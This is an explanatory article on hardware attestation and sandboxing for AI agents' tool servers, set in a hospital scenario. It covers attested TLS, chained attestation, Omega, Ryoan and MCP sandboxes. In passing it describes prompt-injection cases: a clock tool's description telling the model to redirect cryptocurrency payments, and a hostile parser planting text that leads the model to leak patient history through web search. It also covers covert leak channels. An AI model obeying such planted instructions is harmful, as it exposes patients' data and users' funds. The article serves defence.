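The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own enclave technology. A one-kilobyte request took 6.09 milliseconds from Linux, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from macOS, between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds more than with ordinary TLS. Most of the extra time was spent producing the hardware report, which took 3.37 milliseconds on average. The added time on Linux stayed close to 4 milliseconds when they increased the network's round-trip time to 100 milliseconds. Transfers of 64 megabytes took at most 4.6 per cent longer than with ordinary TLS. With mutual attestation between two enclaves, the one-kilobyte exchange took 8.88 milliseconds.

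Attesting each connection adds only a few milliseconds to a tool call, too little for a doctor waiting for an answer to notice, but it puts a noticeable load on the scheduling company's server. With 64 simultaneous connections, TLSLatch, which attests every connection separately, handled about 271 requests a second, less than a tenth of the rate of ordinary TLS. A variant that attests connections in batches handled 2,894, or 94 per cent of the ordinary rate. The test opened a new connection for each request, but a client that sends several calls over one connection would incur the overhead only once.

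The batch variant would be a poor choice for patient data because the client sends its requests before any confirmation arrives. On average, the oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds for that confirmation.

### The state of the standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on attested TLS, named SEAT. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that supports one-way and mutual attestation and gives fresh evidence for each connection. The group may define extensions to TLS 1.3 but may not change its messages or key derivation. The charter also calls for formal analysis alongside the drafting, which is sensible given how the earlier proposals fared.

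The charter leaves open whether attestation should happen during or after the handshake. By the summer of 2026, the two candidate protocols were still individual drafts that the group had not endorsed. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) had the same status. Four of the five people who wrote the August draft for attestation during the handshake also co-wrote the July draft for attestation afterwards.

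The August draft contains a new binding, in which the server's evidence includes a value computed from both opening messages of the handshake, and so from both key shares, together with the server's public key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that relay attacks remain possible because this value contains no shared secret. They also question the extra complexity, since long connections need repeated attestation after the handshake anyway.

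Their objection on complexity is stronger than the one on relays. TLSLatch's binding contains no shared secret either, and the argument for it seems to apply here too. An attacker who inserts his own key share changes the value, and an honest enclave would sign only the value for its own handshake. This holds only if the enclave computes the value itself. Sheffer and colleagues also allow a version in which the TLS software runs outside the enclave and passes the value in, and an attacker who controlled the machine running that software could request evidence for any handshake he chose. They acknowledge that the two versions often differ in security and that their design still needs formal validation.

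Until the group settles on a protocol, the hospital and the scheduling company would have to agree on a product, and the hospital's software would need separate support for each attested tool that used a different one.

### When the tool's provider owns the machine

All these protocols assume that nobody can forge evidence. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company can reasonably assume this, because the people with an interest in its data rarely have access to the data centre. But a tool provider may keep its server in its own office. It already holds the certificate for its own name, so if it can also break into its own enclave, it meets the condition T ∧ R without attacking anyone's network.

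In 2025, the memory-bus attack TEE.fail made the extraction of attestation keys a practical concern. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the attack works because current server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. An attacker who records the encrypted traffic can work out secrets from these repeats. On Intel machines, the key that signs attestation reports is in main memory, and whoever extracts it can forge reports for any software. Preventing the attack requires a change to the processor's encryption hardware, which Sakurai doesn't expect soon.

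A forged report from the scheduling company would pass the assistant's checks because it would contain the right measurement and the right hash in the user-data field. TLSLatch would accept it too. The remaining defence is to establish who has physical control of the machine, which ordinary attestation doesn't show.

Processor manufacturers offer partial solutions. AMD can give a cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider in each attestation report, but the scheme is meant for cloud companies and works only on AMD hardware. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for a machine's unique identifier, but apply only to Intel's enclaves.

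Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the Intel approach to AMD and Arm machines. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. A client verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the organisation has certified the identifier associated with the report. If an attacker extracts a signing key from his own machine, the reports he forges are still tied to that machine's identifier, which the organisation never certified. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai works for Acompany, which publishes the tool, and tested the Arm version only in emulation.

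An endorsement is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issues it. If the scheduling company certifies machines in its own office, the hospital learns only that the company owns them, and the company can still open them. If the company rents an enclave from a cloud provider that the hospital already trusts, and the provider certifies the machine, the hospital has some assurance that the company's staff can't reach the hardware, although the provider's staff still can.

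Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor would also counter diversion and relay attacks, assuming that stealing an enclave's keys requires physical access. The argument works for diversion, because the attacker's own machine would lack a certificate. It is weaker for relay, because a relayed report comes from the genuine machine, so its identifier matches, and the vulnerability database lists ways to extract the connection key without physical access.

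### Reference values and gateways

In step 5, the assistant also needs a reference value for the calendar. For its own assistant, the hospital can insist on published code and a build it can repeat. It has less influence over a calendar company that serves thousands of customers, and may have to accept whatever hash the company announces or rely on an auditor's approval. An announced hash would expose an intruder's changes to the code, but not dishonest code from the company itself.

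If the company changes its calendar every week, somebody at the hospital has to approve a new value every week before the assistant can connect. Accepting any version that the company has signed keeps the service running, but it also lets through a signed change like the extra line in postmark-mcp.

Many services also place a gateway in front of their servers to spread requests across machines, and the gateway often decrypts requests to do this. If the calendar's gateway runs outside the enclave and terminates the TLS connection, it can read the patient's name even if the enclave itself is sound.

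Gu and colleagues describe two ways around this. The gateway can forward the encrypted connection untouched, so TLS ends inside the enclave. This suits the current version of MCP, in which any copy of a server can answer any request, but the assistant must verify the evidence again whenever a new connection reaches a different copy. Alternatively, the client can encrypt the request a second time for the enclave, and the gateway removes only the outer layer. Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service and Apple's Private Cloud Compute take this second approach.

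A second layer of encryption adds overhead that grows with the amount of data. In tests by Gu and colleagues, sending 64 megabytes from a Linux client took 82.4 per cent less time with TLSLatch than with Alibaba's method. The software for that method also used about 700 megabytes of memory on the client, compared with less than 6 for TLSLatch. The extra time is negligible for a calendar booking, but it might noticeably slow a tool that receives medical scans.

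### What remains when the server offers no attestation

Few tool servers are likely to offer any of this soon. Two-fifths of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues reached didn't require a password, and attestation is far more work for an operator to set up than a login page. The hospital's web search and calendar will probably run on ordinary servers for some time, and the assistant's enclave can verify only where their answers came from.

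The TLS connection ends inside the attested agent, so the agent's code checks the server's certificate, decrypts the reply and can sign a record that a named host returned these bytes in response to this request. The hospital's cloud provider can't alter the reply on its way in or write a false record afterwards.

An ordinary TLS client can't give anyone else the same proof. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so a client could write a reply itself and claim that the server sent it. The enclave's signature is credible because the measurement identifies the program that produced the record, and a reader can check that this program only copies what it receives.

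Town Crier, which Fan Zhang, Ethan Cecchetti and colleagues presented in 2016, introduced this use of an enclave. It supplied website data to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can't fetch web pages themselves. An Intel enclave opened the encrypted connection to a website, extracted the data and signed it, so contracts didn't have to rely on the machine's operator.

Such a record would be most useful to the hospital after something had gone wrong. If the assistant recommended a dangerous dose, the hospital could show that the figure came from a particular website and that neither the cloud provider nor the assistant's code had invented it. The record wouldn't show that the website was right, or that its owner wrote the page, since an intruder could have changed it. The named host may also be a content delivery company that serves pages for the owner, in which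 case the certificate authenticates a machine that the owner doesn't run.

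## Chained attestation when a tool depends on other services

Suppose the scheduling company has moved its calendar server into an enclave, and the hospital's assistant verifies the server over an attested connection before every booking. The calendar server then writes the entry, with the patient's name and clinic, to a database that the company rents as an ordinary cloud service. The database's administrators can read the entry or change its date. The assistant's checks still pass because the evidence covers only the calendar server, not the services behind it.

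Chained attestation extends the checks to the services that the first service depends on. Forough and colleagues list it as one of six open research problems for AI agents, and find that no widely established framework yet combines the available hardware protections from end to end.

### Which services the chain has to cover

Attestation keeps a piece of data confidential only if the hospital, or a party it trusts, has checked the code of every service that receives the data in readable form. A single unchecked service breaks the protection, even if all the others pass.

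Suppose the company's product consists of four services. The calendar server takes bookings, the database stores them, a reminder service texts patients the day before, and a log service collects error messages. Error messages often include the request that failed, so the log service, which is easy to overlook, also receives patients' names and needs attestation like the other three.

Even then the chain would stop at the reminder service, which passes each text to a mobile network. The network's operator can read the text, because SMS isn't end-to-end encrypted, and the hospital can't attest the operator's equipment. A reminder that mentions the kidney clinic discloses the fact that the four enclaves protect. The practical remedy is a message that gives only the time. With web search, the chain stops one step earlier, because Tinfoil's attested search server passes its queries to Exa in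 readable form.

The company can also make P smaller. If the calendar server encrypts each entry with a key that never leaves its enclave, the database receives only ciphertext and can stay on ordinary machines. But the database can then no longer search entries by name, and its operator can still delete entries or return an old copy, such as one showing an appointment the patient has since cancelled. The old copy would decrypt correctly, because the calendar server encrypted it. To detect the substitution, the server needs a record of each entry's latest version that the database's operator can't reset.

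### The assistant checks every service

In RFC 9334, the machine that produces evidence is the Attester, and one program can be both Verifier and Relying Party. The most direct way to cover the chain is to give the assistant both roles for all four services. The hospital then holds four reference values and relies only on its own judgement of the software.

Valid evidence from the database shows that a database with the right code exists, but the calendar server might write its entries to a different one. The hospital therefore has to confirm that the calendar server's code sends entries only to a database whose evidence the server has checked, which means the calendar server does some of the verification even in this design.

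The assistant also needs evidence from machines that companies usually keep off the public internet. Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to collect such evidence without a direct connection, using the example of a large network router built from several modules. Only the main module, the "lead Attester", can communicate with an outside Verifier. It collects signed evidence from the other modules and forwards it with its own statement of how they fit together. The calendar server could do this for the other three services. It couldn't forge their evidence, but it could leave a service out, so the hospital would depend on the calendar server's code to report the layout accurately.

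The company may not want to share all four sets of evidence, because they would give every customer a map of its systems. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can help an attacker by showing that a device runs a vulnerable version of its firmware.

### Each service checks the next

Alternatively, the calendar server can act as Verifier and Relying Party for the three services behind it. Its policy lists the measurements it accepts, and it sends entries only to services that match. The policy is part of the server's measured configuration, so the hospital can read it before accepting the server's reference value. Birkholz and colleagues describe the principle that a Relying Party can first appraise a system as an Attester and, if it accepts that system, also accept it as a Verifier for others.

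The hospital now checks one set of evidence instead of four. But unless it examines the database, the reminder service and the log service itself, it relies on whoever wrote the policy to have judged those programs correctly. A policy can also accept any program signed with the company's key, including a harmful one.

Fixed hashes cause a problem when two services check each other. The database should check the calendar server too, since otherwise an unapproved program could query it. But if each service's policy contains the other's hash, nobody can compute either hash first, because inserting one changes the other. The two services need a signing key or a list that lies outside both measurements.

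### A coordinator checks every member

Edgeless Systems has built two products around such a list, which it calls a manifest. MarbleRun works with Intel's process enclaves, and Contrast works with confidential virtual machines under Kubernetes, which is commonly used to run containers across many computers. In both, a program called the Coordinator runs in its own enclave and admits only services that match the manifest.

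Edgeless Systems' *Attestation* sets out the sequence for MarbleRun:

1. The Coordinator creates a root certificate and obtains evidence that contains the certificate's hash.
2. An administrator checks this evidence and uploads the manifest, which holds the expected measurement of each service.
3. Each service generates a key and a certificate when it starts, and sends the Coordinator evidence that contains the certificate's hash.
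4. If the measurement is in the manifest, the Coordinator issues the service a new certificate under its own authority. The services use these certificates to recognise one another.

A customer of the finished application checks the Coordinator's evidence, downloads the manifest, and confirms that it lists the expected services with the expected measurements. The administrator or operator has to give the customer the Coordinator's reference value. The hospital would get this value from the scheduling company, so the check is much stronger if the hospital can build the Coordinator from source.

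Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* maps the design onto the roles in RFC 9334. The services are Attesters, the Coordinator and a command-line tool are Verifiers, and the operator or data owner is the Relying Party. The command-line tool has built-in reference values for the Coordinator, so a tampered copy could approve a fake Coordinator. Edgeless therefore treats this tool as the root of trust for the whole deployment. Contrast's evidence is linked to the machine's public key by a hash of that key, and a relay with a stolen key can defeat this kind of link.

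For each Contrast service, the manifest holds the hash of a policy document that fixes which container images may run, which environment variables and mount points they may use, and which requests the host may make of the virtual machine. According to Edgeless Systems' *The manifest*, an operator can also list the identifiers of permitted processors. That would help against a company that keeps a server in its own office, if someone the hospital trusts has read the identifiers in person at the machines. Edgeless warns that an identifier obtained remotely may come from a hostile machine.

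The hospital relies on whoever can change the manifest. In Contrast, the manifest lists the owners' keys, and the holder of any one of them can install a new manifest alone. MarbleRun requires every user with permission for a full update to acknowledge the update, according to Edgeless Systems' *Updating a manifest*. If the scheduling company gave the hospital that permission, the hospital could block a change. A key in Contrast would let the hospital install a new manifest but not block the company's changes.

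| Design | What the hospital verifies | Whose judgement it relies on | Effect of a new database version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant checks every service | Evidence from four services | Its own | New reference value in the assistant |
| Each service checks the next | The calendar server's evidence and policy | Whoever wrote the policy | New measurement for the calendar server |
| Coordinator | The Coordinator's evidence and the manifest | Whoever can change the manifest | New manifest |

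The manifest determines which services may join, but a service that has joined can still open an ordinary connection to an outside machine unless its code or a network rule prevents it. None of the three designs would stop the reminder service from sending its texts to the mobile network.

### Omega and differential attestation

An agent also has dependencies inside its own machine. One company may supply the model, another the fine-tuned weights, and a third the program that drives the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to attest all of these together. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor for the model. A separate virtual machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start, which is too slow when one agent launches others on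 demand.

Rechecking every part for each request would take too long, so Omega uses differential attestation. It measures the parts that rarely change only once, then reuses the results.

The first stage covers the platform. The processor measures a small monitor program, which measures and checks the firmware and system software before starting them. The user sends a random challenge, and Omega returns a hardware-signed report that contains the challenge, a hash of the graphics processor's own evidence, and a hash of a fresh public key. The user checks the report and uses the public key to agree on an encryption key with Omega. This exchange happens once per user.

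When someone first uses an application, Omega fetches its code, model, fine-tuned weights and policy from a registry, measures each, and keeps the measurements in protected memory. After each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It then returns a report that combines these new measurements with the stored ones.

| Part | When Omega measures it | Average time |
|---|---|---|
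| Platform | At start-up | 8.3 s |
| Model | At first use | 15.6 s |
| Agent | At first use | 1.6 s |
| Input and output | Every request | About 0.2 s |

The four times add up to 25.7 seconds. Ten requests would need 257 seconds of attestation if Omega repeated everything, but about 27.5 seconds if it measured the first three parts only once. A doctor who asks several questions in a morning would barely notice the wait after the first.

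Bodea and colleagues measured these times on an incomplete prototype that lacked the hardware separation between agents and the software that supervises them, and ran without the measured start-up sequence. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03 per cent to the time an agent takes to finish a task. They give no such estimate for the measured start-up, which a user's trust in every later report depends on.

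### What the formal proof establishes

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. Their attacker can read, change and drop any message on the network. The analysis took about 200 seconds and confirmed two properties. After platform attestation, the user shares a secret key with a genuine Omega instance, and the attacker doesn't know the key. The second property concerns individual results. In slightly simplified notation, it reads

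Accept(U, r, d) ∧ Requires(r, c) ⇒ Executed(d, r, c) earlier ∧ the attacker never learns r or d.

Here U is the user, r the request, d the result, and c the configuration the request requires. If the user accepts a result, a genuine instance with that configuration computed it for that request.

The configuration c consists of the application, the model, the data and the agent's policy, with no entry for a tool server. If the assistant puts part of the hospital's request into a web search, the search company learns that part, regardless of what the theorem guarantees about attackers on the network. The proof also assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly and that Omega reaches the registry over secure, attested channels. It therefore doesn't cover a forged hardware report like those produced by the TEE.fail attack, and Omega's threat model excludes all physical attacks.

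The analysis models platform attestation and agent execution separately. Each model satisfies its own property, but the two stages aren't proved secure together. A proof about a protocol also doesn't show that the code implementing it is correct, so the analysis gives little assurance about a prototype that lacks some of the protections.

### Approved components and "tool attestation"

Omega's designers assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once Omega has validated it, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise. This means trusting that whoever approved the hash knew what the program would do with any input. That is plausible for a dose calculator of a few hundred lines, but much less so for a language model, whose behaviour nobody can determine by inspecting its weights. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against hidden backdoors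 in models. It would stop a cloud company from substituting a doctored model, but it would miss a backdoor in the provider's original model, because that model would have the approved hash.

Omega doesn't rely on this assumption alone for the agent's actions, since a separate policy engine checks each tool call. The services behind a tool have no such check, so the hospital needs the assumption to hold for every one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the scheduling company's four services has an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of a serious flaw that its reviewers missed. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. Sending patients' names to fewer services would lower this figure, but attesting all four would not.

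Bodea and colleagues also list "tool attestation" as a defence against poisoned tool descriptions and tools that imitate others, and "MCP server attestation" as a defence against impostor servers. They treat outside tools as untrusted until Omega has measured and authenticated them. But their list of what differential attestation covers includes the monitor, the graphics processor, the system software, the agent's code, the models, the fine-tuned weights and the user's inputs, and omits tools and tool servers. External services are also outside the set of components they trust. Their attack tests don't resolve this, because they left out tool poisoning on the ground that Omega prevents it by design.

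The term could have a clear meaning for a tool that runs inside Omega's virtual machine, since Omega could hash the tool's code as it does an agent's. Omega can't do this for the scheduling company's calendar, because that code runs on someone else's computer. It could hash the calendar's description, which would reveal a change in the wording but not in the program behind it. It could also require an OAuth login, which shows who has permission to connect.

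To attest a remote tool in the sense of RFC 9334, Omega would have to act as a Verifier. The calendar server would need to produce evidence from its own hardware, and somebody would have to give Omega a reference value for the server. Bodea and colleagues describe no such exchange. In their sample program, the developer selects a market-data tool by name alone. For remote tools, a hospital should therefore read the "tool attestation" entry as a goal rather than a feature Omega already provides.

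### How old the evidence is

The assistant's random challenge shows that the calendar server's evidence is new, but not when the calendar server last checked the database. Contrast verifies each service at launch, so a database that started in March could still be trusted in October based on its March check. Repeating the check would return the same measurement, since a measurement records how the enclave started, but it could reveal that the processor's firmware is out of date or that the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.

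Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to check that evidence is recent. A timestamp is simple but needs a reliable clock, and many enclaves only have access to a clock outside their protection. A random challenge needs no clock, but every Verifier has to issue and track its own challenges, which adds a round trip at each step of the chain. The third method uses a shared identifier that a distributor sends out at regular intervals, and evidence is considered fresh if it contains a recent identifier. This suits a chain well because all four services can use the same identifier, but the hospital also has to rely on the distributor.

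Delays can build up when services pass on stored verdicts. If the calendar server shows the assistant a day-old verdict on the database, and that verdict rests on a day-old check of the log service, the assistant learns about the log service as it was two days ago. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that even fresh evidence can be out of date, since a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

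### Who approves 208 measurements a year

Suppose the scheduling company updates each of its four services once a week. Someone then has to approve 4 × 52 = 208 new measurements a year for this one tool.

If the assistant checks every service itself, the hospital has to approve all 208 releases a year. If each service checks the next, the company adds 156 new hashes a year to the calendar server's policy for the three services behind it. Each added hash changes the calendar server's measurement, as does each of its own 52 releases. The hospital faces 208 new calendar measurements a year if the company releases every update separately, or 52 if it releases all four together each week. When the assistant's measured configuration includes the calendar server's reference value, the assistant's own measurement changes just as often, and the hospital's software has to accept those new measurements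 too. A coordinator avoids this knock-on effect because its measurement changes only when its own software does, but the hospital still has between 52 and 208 new manifests a year to consider.

Releasing updates together reduces the number of decisions but not the amount of code to review. If a reviewer spent two hours on each changed program, the calendar would require 416 hours of review a year, more than ten working weeks. Most hospitals would probably skip that review and accept whatever the company signs.

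Some rules need less upkeep. Birkholz and colleagues note that a reference value can be a range instead of a single value, and Contrast uses a minimum version for processor firmware. A minimum works there because the manufacturer raises the number when it fixes a security flaw. The scheduling company could number its own releases in the same way, but the hospital would then have to trust the company's numbering. Minimum versions also go out of date. For AMD processors, Edgeless tells operators to download the latest firmware package and look up the current number in its release notes.

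During an update, the old and new versions of a service usually run side by side, so the policy has to accept both. The old measurement then remains valid until somebody removes it. If the update fixed a security flaw, an attacker who controls the company's machines could start the old version, and it would still pass attestation. MarbleRun and Contrast address this with certificates. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* explains that Contrast's Coordinator replaces its signing certificate with every new manifest, so updated services no longer accept certificates from before the change.

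Whether the hospital notices such a change depends on which certificate its assistant has stored. If the assistant trusts only the certificate that the Coordinator replaces, its next connection fails and it has to examine the new manifest. But the Coordinator also has a root certificate, which Edgeless Systems' *service mesh* documentation describes as long-lived. An assistant that trusts the root will keep connecting without learning that the list of approved programs has changed.

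Withdrawing a version stops it from receiving new data, but the entries it stored remain. Contrast gives each service a secret for encrypting its storage, derived from a seed and an identifier in the manifest. The secret stays the same across updates as long as the identifier does, so a new version of the database can read the old entries. However, anyone with an owner's key could install a manifest that gives the database's identifier, and therefore its secret, to a program written to copy out every appointment. Before the hospital lets the calendar keep years of appointments, it needs to know who holds those keys as well as which programs the manifest lists today.

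## Running tools inside the attested boundary

The hospital could avoid most of those approvals by running the tool inside the assistant's enclave. There would then be no remote server to authenticate and no chain of services behind it, and the patient's record would stay in memory that the cloud company can't read. This works only for tools that don't need to contact outside services.

A document parser is a good example. The hospital receives referral letters as PDFs, and the assistant needs their text. PDF is complicated, so the hospital would rather use an existing parser than write its own, even if the parser is too long for its staff to read line by line. If another company runs the parser as a remote service, that company can read every letter. If the parser runs inside the boundary, the main remaining danger is the parser itself, and the harm it can do depends on where inside the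 boundary it runs.

### Three places for a document parser

The simplest option is to load the parser into the same process as the agent, so that the measurement covers the code of both. But all code in a process shares the same memory, so a hostile parser could read every record the assistant holds, its login tokens for the calendar, and the private key for its encrypted connections. An attacker with that key could carry out the relay attack. The parser could also send data out over the assistant's network connection.

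The in-process option adds almost nothing to memory use or start-up time. Its drawback is the extra review, since each new version of the parser changes the assistant's measurement and has to be read as carefully as the agent's own code.

In a confidential virtual machine, the hospital can instead put the parser in a sandbox, a restricted process with its own memory, no network connection and access only to the files it receives. The assistant passes in one letter and gets text back. The measurement covers the operating system and the sandbox's rules, and it also covers the parser if the hospital builds the parser into the machine's image. A hostile parser can read the current letter and return false text, but to reach other records it would have to exploit a flaw in the kernel, which it shares with the assistant.

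Running a tool in a sandbox adds little delay. Bühler and colleagues put five MCP servers in containers, a common form of sandbox, on ordinary computers. The containers added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to start-up and less than a millisecond to typical operations after that. Updating the parser in the image still changes the measurement, but the new version is easier to review. A parser without network access can't send letters to an outside address, so the reviewer can concentrate on the sandbox's rules, which rarely change.

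The third option gives the parser its own attested virtual machine, which the assistant verifies over attested TLS. If the parser breaks out of its sandbox, it controls a machine that holds none of the assistant's other records or keys. But it still receives every letter the assistant sends it and could store letters about many patients. If its machine has a network connection, it could also send them to an outsider, so the hospital has to check the machine's network rules as well as its code.

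| | Agent's own process | Sandbox in the same virtual machine | Separate attested machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measurement covers | Agent and parser together | Operating system, sandbox rules and any parser in the image | The parser's machine, in a measurement of its own |
| What a hostile parser can reach | All records, login tokens and keys | The current letter, and more only through a kernel flaw | Every letter it receives, and any address its network allows |
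| Extra memory | The parser | The parser and a small sandbox | A second operating system |
| Extra start-up time | Almost none | Under half a second on ordinary machines | About 18 seconds, if it matches the figure Bodea and colleagues give for one virtual machine per agent |
| Work for each update | New assistant measurement and a full review | New assistant measurement and a lighter review | New reference value for the parser's machine |

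The sandbox is the best choice for the parser. The agent's own process is good enough for a dose calculator of a few hundred lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. A separate machine is justified when a tool needs different hardware, or when it runs unreviewed code that would make a kernel flaw disastrous.

A code runner is a tool of that kind. A doctor might ask the assistant to plot a patient's kidney results, and the model would write a short program to do it. The measurement covers the interpreter that runs the program, but not the program itself, because the model writes it during the conversation. Text planted in a referral letter could influence the program. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75 per cent of hostile shell commands ran successfully on agents without isolation. The hospital therefore has to rely on the sandbox to contain the program,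 and should start a new sandbox for each patient.

### How Ryoan confines untrusted code

Most enclave software protects a program the user trusts from an operator the user doesn't. With the parser, the hospital trusts neither the developer nor the cloud company, and the two might work together. Butler Lampson described the general problem of confining a program in 1973. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a research prototype for situations like the hospital's, used Intel's then-new process enclaves to confine programs on machines the user doesn't control.

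Each Ryoan enclave contains a small trusted sandbox and one untrusted program, known as a module. The sandbox builds on Google's Native Client, which inspects a program's machine code before running it and keeps the program within its own memory. A request passes through five steps:

1. The hardware measures the sandbox. The sandbox inspects the module and checks its developer's signature.
2. The module prepares itself with ordinary access to files and the network. It can load a virus database, for example, because it hasn't yet seen anybody's secrets.
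3. The user checks the enclave's evidence and sends the data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. When the data arrives, the sandbox stops passing the module's system calls, its requests to the operating system, to the machine outside. It provides memory and temporary files inside the enclave instead.
5. The module writes its answer. The sandbox sends the answer on and returns the module's memory to its state before the data arrived.

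Several modules from different companies can handle a request in turn. In one example, a genetic-testing company analyses a user's health data and passes part of the work to Amazon's machine-learning service. The user approves the arrangement of modules in advance. Each sandbox tags data with every party whose secrets the data contains, and confines any module that has received another party's data. A company can remove only its own tag, so Amazon's module can't release the user's data or the testing company's research.

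A malicious module can leak secrets even when it is cut off from the network and the operating system. It could vary something the machine's operator can observe, such as the length of its answer, to pass on a few bits at a time. Hunt and colleagues examined several of these covert channels.

| Channel | How a module could use it | What Ryoan does |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Encode a patient number in the size and number of its file reads | Handles them inside the enclave |
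| Output | Vary the length of the answer | Pads or cuts the answer to a length that depends only on the input's size |
| Stored data | Save one request's data and leak it during later requests | Resets the module after each request and allows no lasting storage |
| Processing time | Finish early for "yes" and late for "no" | Limits the module to one such signal per request |
| Processor and memory | Vary its page faults or its use of shared caches | Nothing |

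Processing time is the hardest of these for software to control. If the sandbox lets a module finish only at k preset times, the finishing time reveals at most log₂ k bits, or three bits for eight times. But a module that can draw random numbers could leak a different bit each time it received the same record, and eventually the whole record. A single fixed time would close the channel, but every request would take as long as the slowest one. Hunt and colleagues left the fixed-time version to later work. They also said that each of the hardware channels defeats Ryoan's purpose and that processor makers would have to close them.

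Ryoan's prototype identifies a module by its developer's signing key, so a new version loads without anyone's approval. A parser update with an extra line like the one in postmark-mcp would load, but the line couldn't send a letter anywhere. The user has to trust the sandbox, which changes rarely, but doesn't have to review each module for leaks. Ryoan can't verify that a module works correctly, so a dose calculator that returned wrong answers would also load.

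### What confinement cost in Ryoan's tests

Hunt and colleagues ran four applications both in Ryoan and on ordinary Linux. Image recognition took 27 per cent longer in Ryoan, email filtering 48 per cent, translation 91 per cent and disease prediction 419 per cent. Disease prediction slowed the most because each request involved only about a millisecond of work, so the time added by padding, resetting and running in an enclave was large by comparison. The same overhead would add a few milliseconds to each answer from a dose calculator, too little for a doctor to notice.

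Start-up was a bigger problem. The virus scanner in the email application occupied 404 megabytes and took about 25 seconds to load its database, then needed only an eighth of a second per email. Restarting it for every message would have made it too slow to use. Ryoan instead saves a copy of the module's memory after start-up. After each request, it restores the parts that changed, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. A hospital could reset a parser between patients in the same way.

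The researchers simulated part of these results because Ryoan needs features of Intel's second enclave version, which no processor they could buy offered. They added delays to stand in for the missing instructions. If those instructions took ten times as long as assumed, the email application would run 25 per cent slower and the translation application 4 per cent slower. The figures are also ten years old and come from a laptop, so they are more useful for showing which workloads slow down most than for predicting the slowdown on a current server.

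### Why an agent is harder to confine

An agent doesn't satisfy two of Ryoan's assumptions. One is that the final answer goes only to the user who supplied the data. The hospital's parser returns its answer to the model, which may call web search next. A hostile parser without a network connection could still plant an instruction in a letter's text that gets the model to send the patient's history out through the search tool, even though the parser's sandbox worked as designed.

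Ryoan also lets each module process an input only once, so it forbids loops between modules. An agent, however, works in a loop and may send the parser the same letter several times while answering one question. Each call gives the parser another chance to leak information through its processing time. The assistant could reduce this risk by reusing the extracted text.

Confidential virtual machines make leaks through system calls less of a concern than they were in 2016. An Intel process enclave relies on an operating system outside its boundary for files and network access, so the machine's operator can watch its requests. In a confidential virtual machine, the operating system is inside the boundary, so the cloud company can't see the parser's system calls, though it can still see the machine's disk and network traffic.

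### Sandboxes for MCP tools

Ryoan's modules have to be programs compiled for its sandbox, and they can't generate new code as they run. Bühler and colleagues cite a count in which 93.3 per cent of MCP servers use JavaScript or Python. Their system, AgentBound, can confine these servers without changes to them. It runs each server in its own container and gets the permissions each one needs, such as reading files or using the network, from a short list that accompanies the server. The user then approves specific folders and addresses, and AgentBound blocks everything else.

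Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 hostile or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all nine attacks that tried to go beyond the server's permissions, such as one in which a map server switched to an attacker's address. It missed attacks that stayed within those permissions. For example, a clock tool's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments that a different tool would make. The clock tool itself did nothing forbidden, so its container did not block the attack. A poisoned letter from the hospital's parser would get through in the same way.

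A sandbox can also help the hospital examine a tool before adopting it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, which plants recognisable values in a tool's settings, files and inputs, runs the tool, and checks whether those values appear in text that the model would read. SandScope can run some tools in a WebAssembly sandbox, which gives them only the files and settings the tester selects and blocks or controls network access. Unmodified MCP servers run outside that sandbox, and the researchers advise adding a container when testing untrusted ones.

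SandScope completed a basic run on 35 of 100 MCP code repositories. It reran 33 of these with more targeted tests and found planted values in the output of 12. Those 12 repositories did not necessarily leak secrets, because SandScope also counts tools that repeat their own input. A clean result doesn't prove that a tool is safe, because SandScope looks only for the planted values and simple encodings of them, and would miss a stolen value that the tool had encrypted.

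Neither AgentBound nor SandScope uses hardware attestation. AgentBound relies on the Docker container software and the Linux kernel, and on a rented machine an administrator could change either without the hospital finding out. Running AgentBound in a confidential virtual machine would include its rules in the measurement. However, the container downloads the server's package from a public library before it restricts the network, so the measurement would cover the program that downloads the package but not the package itself. The hospital could fix this by building the package into the measured image.

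### Tools that have to stay outside

A tool can move inside the assistant's enclave if its code and data fit there and all it does is return an answer. Calculators, code runners and document parsers qualify. Email and payments don't, because a message has to reach someone else's mailbox and a payment has to change a bank's records. The scheduling company's calendar also has to stay outside, because patients and other clinics use it too and a private copy would soon be out of date.

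Most popular MCP servers probably fail the test. Bühler and colleagues had a language model read the code of the 296 servers with the most GitHub stars and list what each one required. They estimate that 83.1 per cent need outgoing network access. Two of the researchers made their own lists for 48 servers, and 787 of 816 entries matched the model's, so the estimate is reasonable for this sample. Hospitals may use different servers.

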